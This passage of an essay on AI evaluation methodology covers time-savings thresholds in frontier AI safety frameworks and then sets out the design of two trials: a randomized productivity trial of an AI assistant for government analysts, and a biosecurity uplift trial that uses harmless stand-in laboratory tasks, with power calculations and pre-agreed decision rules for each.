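Time savings are more useful for assessing thresholds that concern skilled users. In its recent assessments, Anthropic considers whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. A trial could test for a speedup by timing experts, if it held the quality of the result constant and counted the whole project, including failed attempts and waiting. Timing could not show whether the model had helped the experts make something they could never have made without it.

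OpenAI's 2025 framework has one threshold that refers directly to time. A model counts as "critical" for self-improvement if, for example, it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This is a time savings factor of 5 for a whole company's research. Timing individual programmers can't establish it, because researchers who code faster still have to wait for experiments and computing power. The company would have to compare dates and results over months, and separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff or hardware. The acceleration would already have happened by then, so the measure is more useful for confirming it than for warning of it.

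### A trial for a productivity decision

Suppose a government department with 430 analysts, in 86 teams of five, is considering an AI assistant. It wants to know whether the analysts could answer the same requests for briefings in fewer paid hours, without making serious mistakes more often.

The department randomly assigns 43 teams to get the assistant immediately and the other 43 to get it eight weeks later. Randomizing whole teams limits how much AI output the two arms share. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use, which should reduce the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. The control arm keeps its existing software, including any AI features, because the decision is whether to add the assistant to what people already have.

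Requests come from outside the department, and managers allocate them without regard to who has the assistant. Analysts therefore can't hold back work they would hate to do without AI, or add easy work nobody asked for.

The primary outcome is the number of paid hours until a reviewer accepts the briefing, including the reviewer's time and any revisions. Reviewers use a fixed standard and don't know which teams have the assistant. If a team gives up on a request, another team in the same arm takes over and its hours are added to the first team's, so difficult requests stay in the results.

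A study with 215 analysts per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% time saving if analysts' average hours typically differ by about a third and are only slightly similar among teammates. If each analyst writes 20 briefings, each arm would produce 4,300. Auditors would check a random 2,300 from each arm for severe errors, including invented facts.

The department decides in advance to buy the assistant if the saved hours are worth more than the licences and training cost, and if the confidence interval rules out a rise of more than one percentage point in severe errors. It also reports the last four weeks separately, because people will still be learning to use the assistant at first. The measured saving applies only to existing requests. To learn what analysts would achieve with the extra hours, the department would have to let them choose new work and ask the people who receive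 it how much it is worth.

### A trial for a misuse decision

A company wants to know whether its new model lets more novices carry out difficult laboratory work. The trial recruits 200 people with little laboratory experience to do several linked tasks, which are a harmless stand-in for the work of concern. Half can use the internet but not LLMs. The other half can use the internet and one fixed version of the model, with its safeguards switched off, and receive thorough training in using it.

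The primary outcome is the share of participants assigned to each arm who complete the whole sequence within 12 weeks. Participants who drop out count as not completing it. Assessors test the final samples without knowing which arm they came from. Researchers also report completion rates at four and eight weeks to show whether the control arm is catching up.

Participants log every attempt, the hours it took and why it failed. The researchers can use the attempts formula to judge whether AI led to more attempts or better ones. After the 12 weeks, everyone tries each task separately with supplied starting materials, so people who got stuck early still provide evidence about the later tasks. The report gives time savings as a secondary outcome beside the completion rates.

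Before the trial, the company and outside biosecurity experts agree on the smallest increase that would matter, say 10 percentage points. The company relaxes its safeguards for this kind of help only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that figure, so a statistically non-significant result is not enough by itself.

If 7% of the control arm succeeds and the model makes no difference, a trial with 100 people per arm has about an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point increase. If the model adds five points, that chance falls to about 25%, and the trial would need more than 500 people per arm to get back to 80%. A company that can't afford that many participants would keep the safeguards in place.
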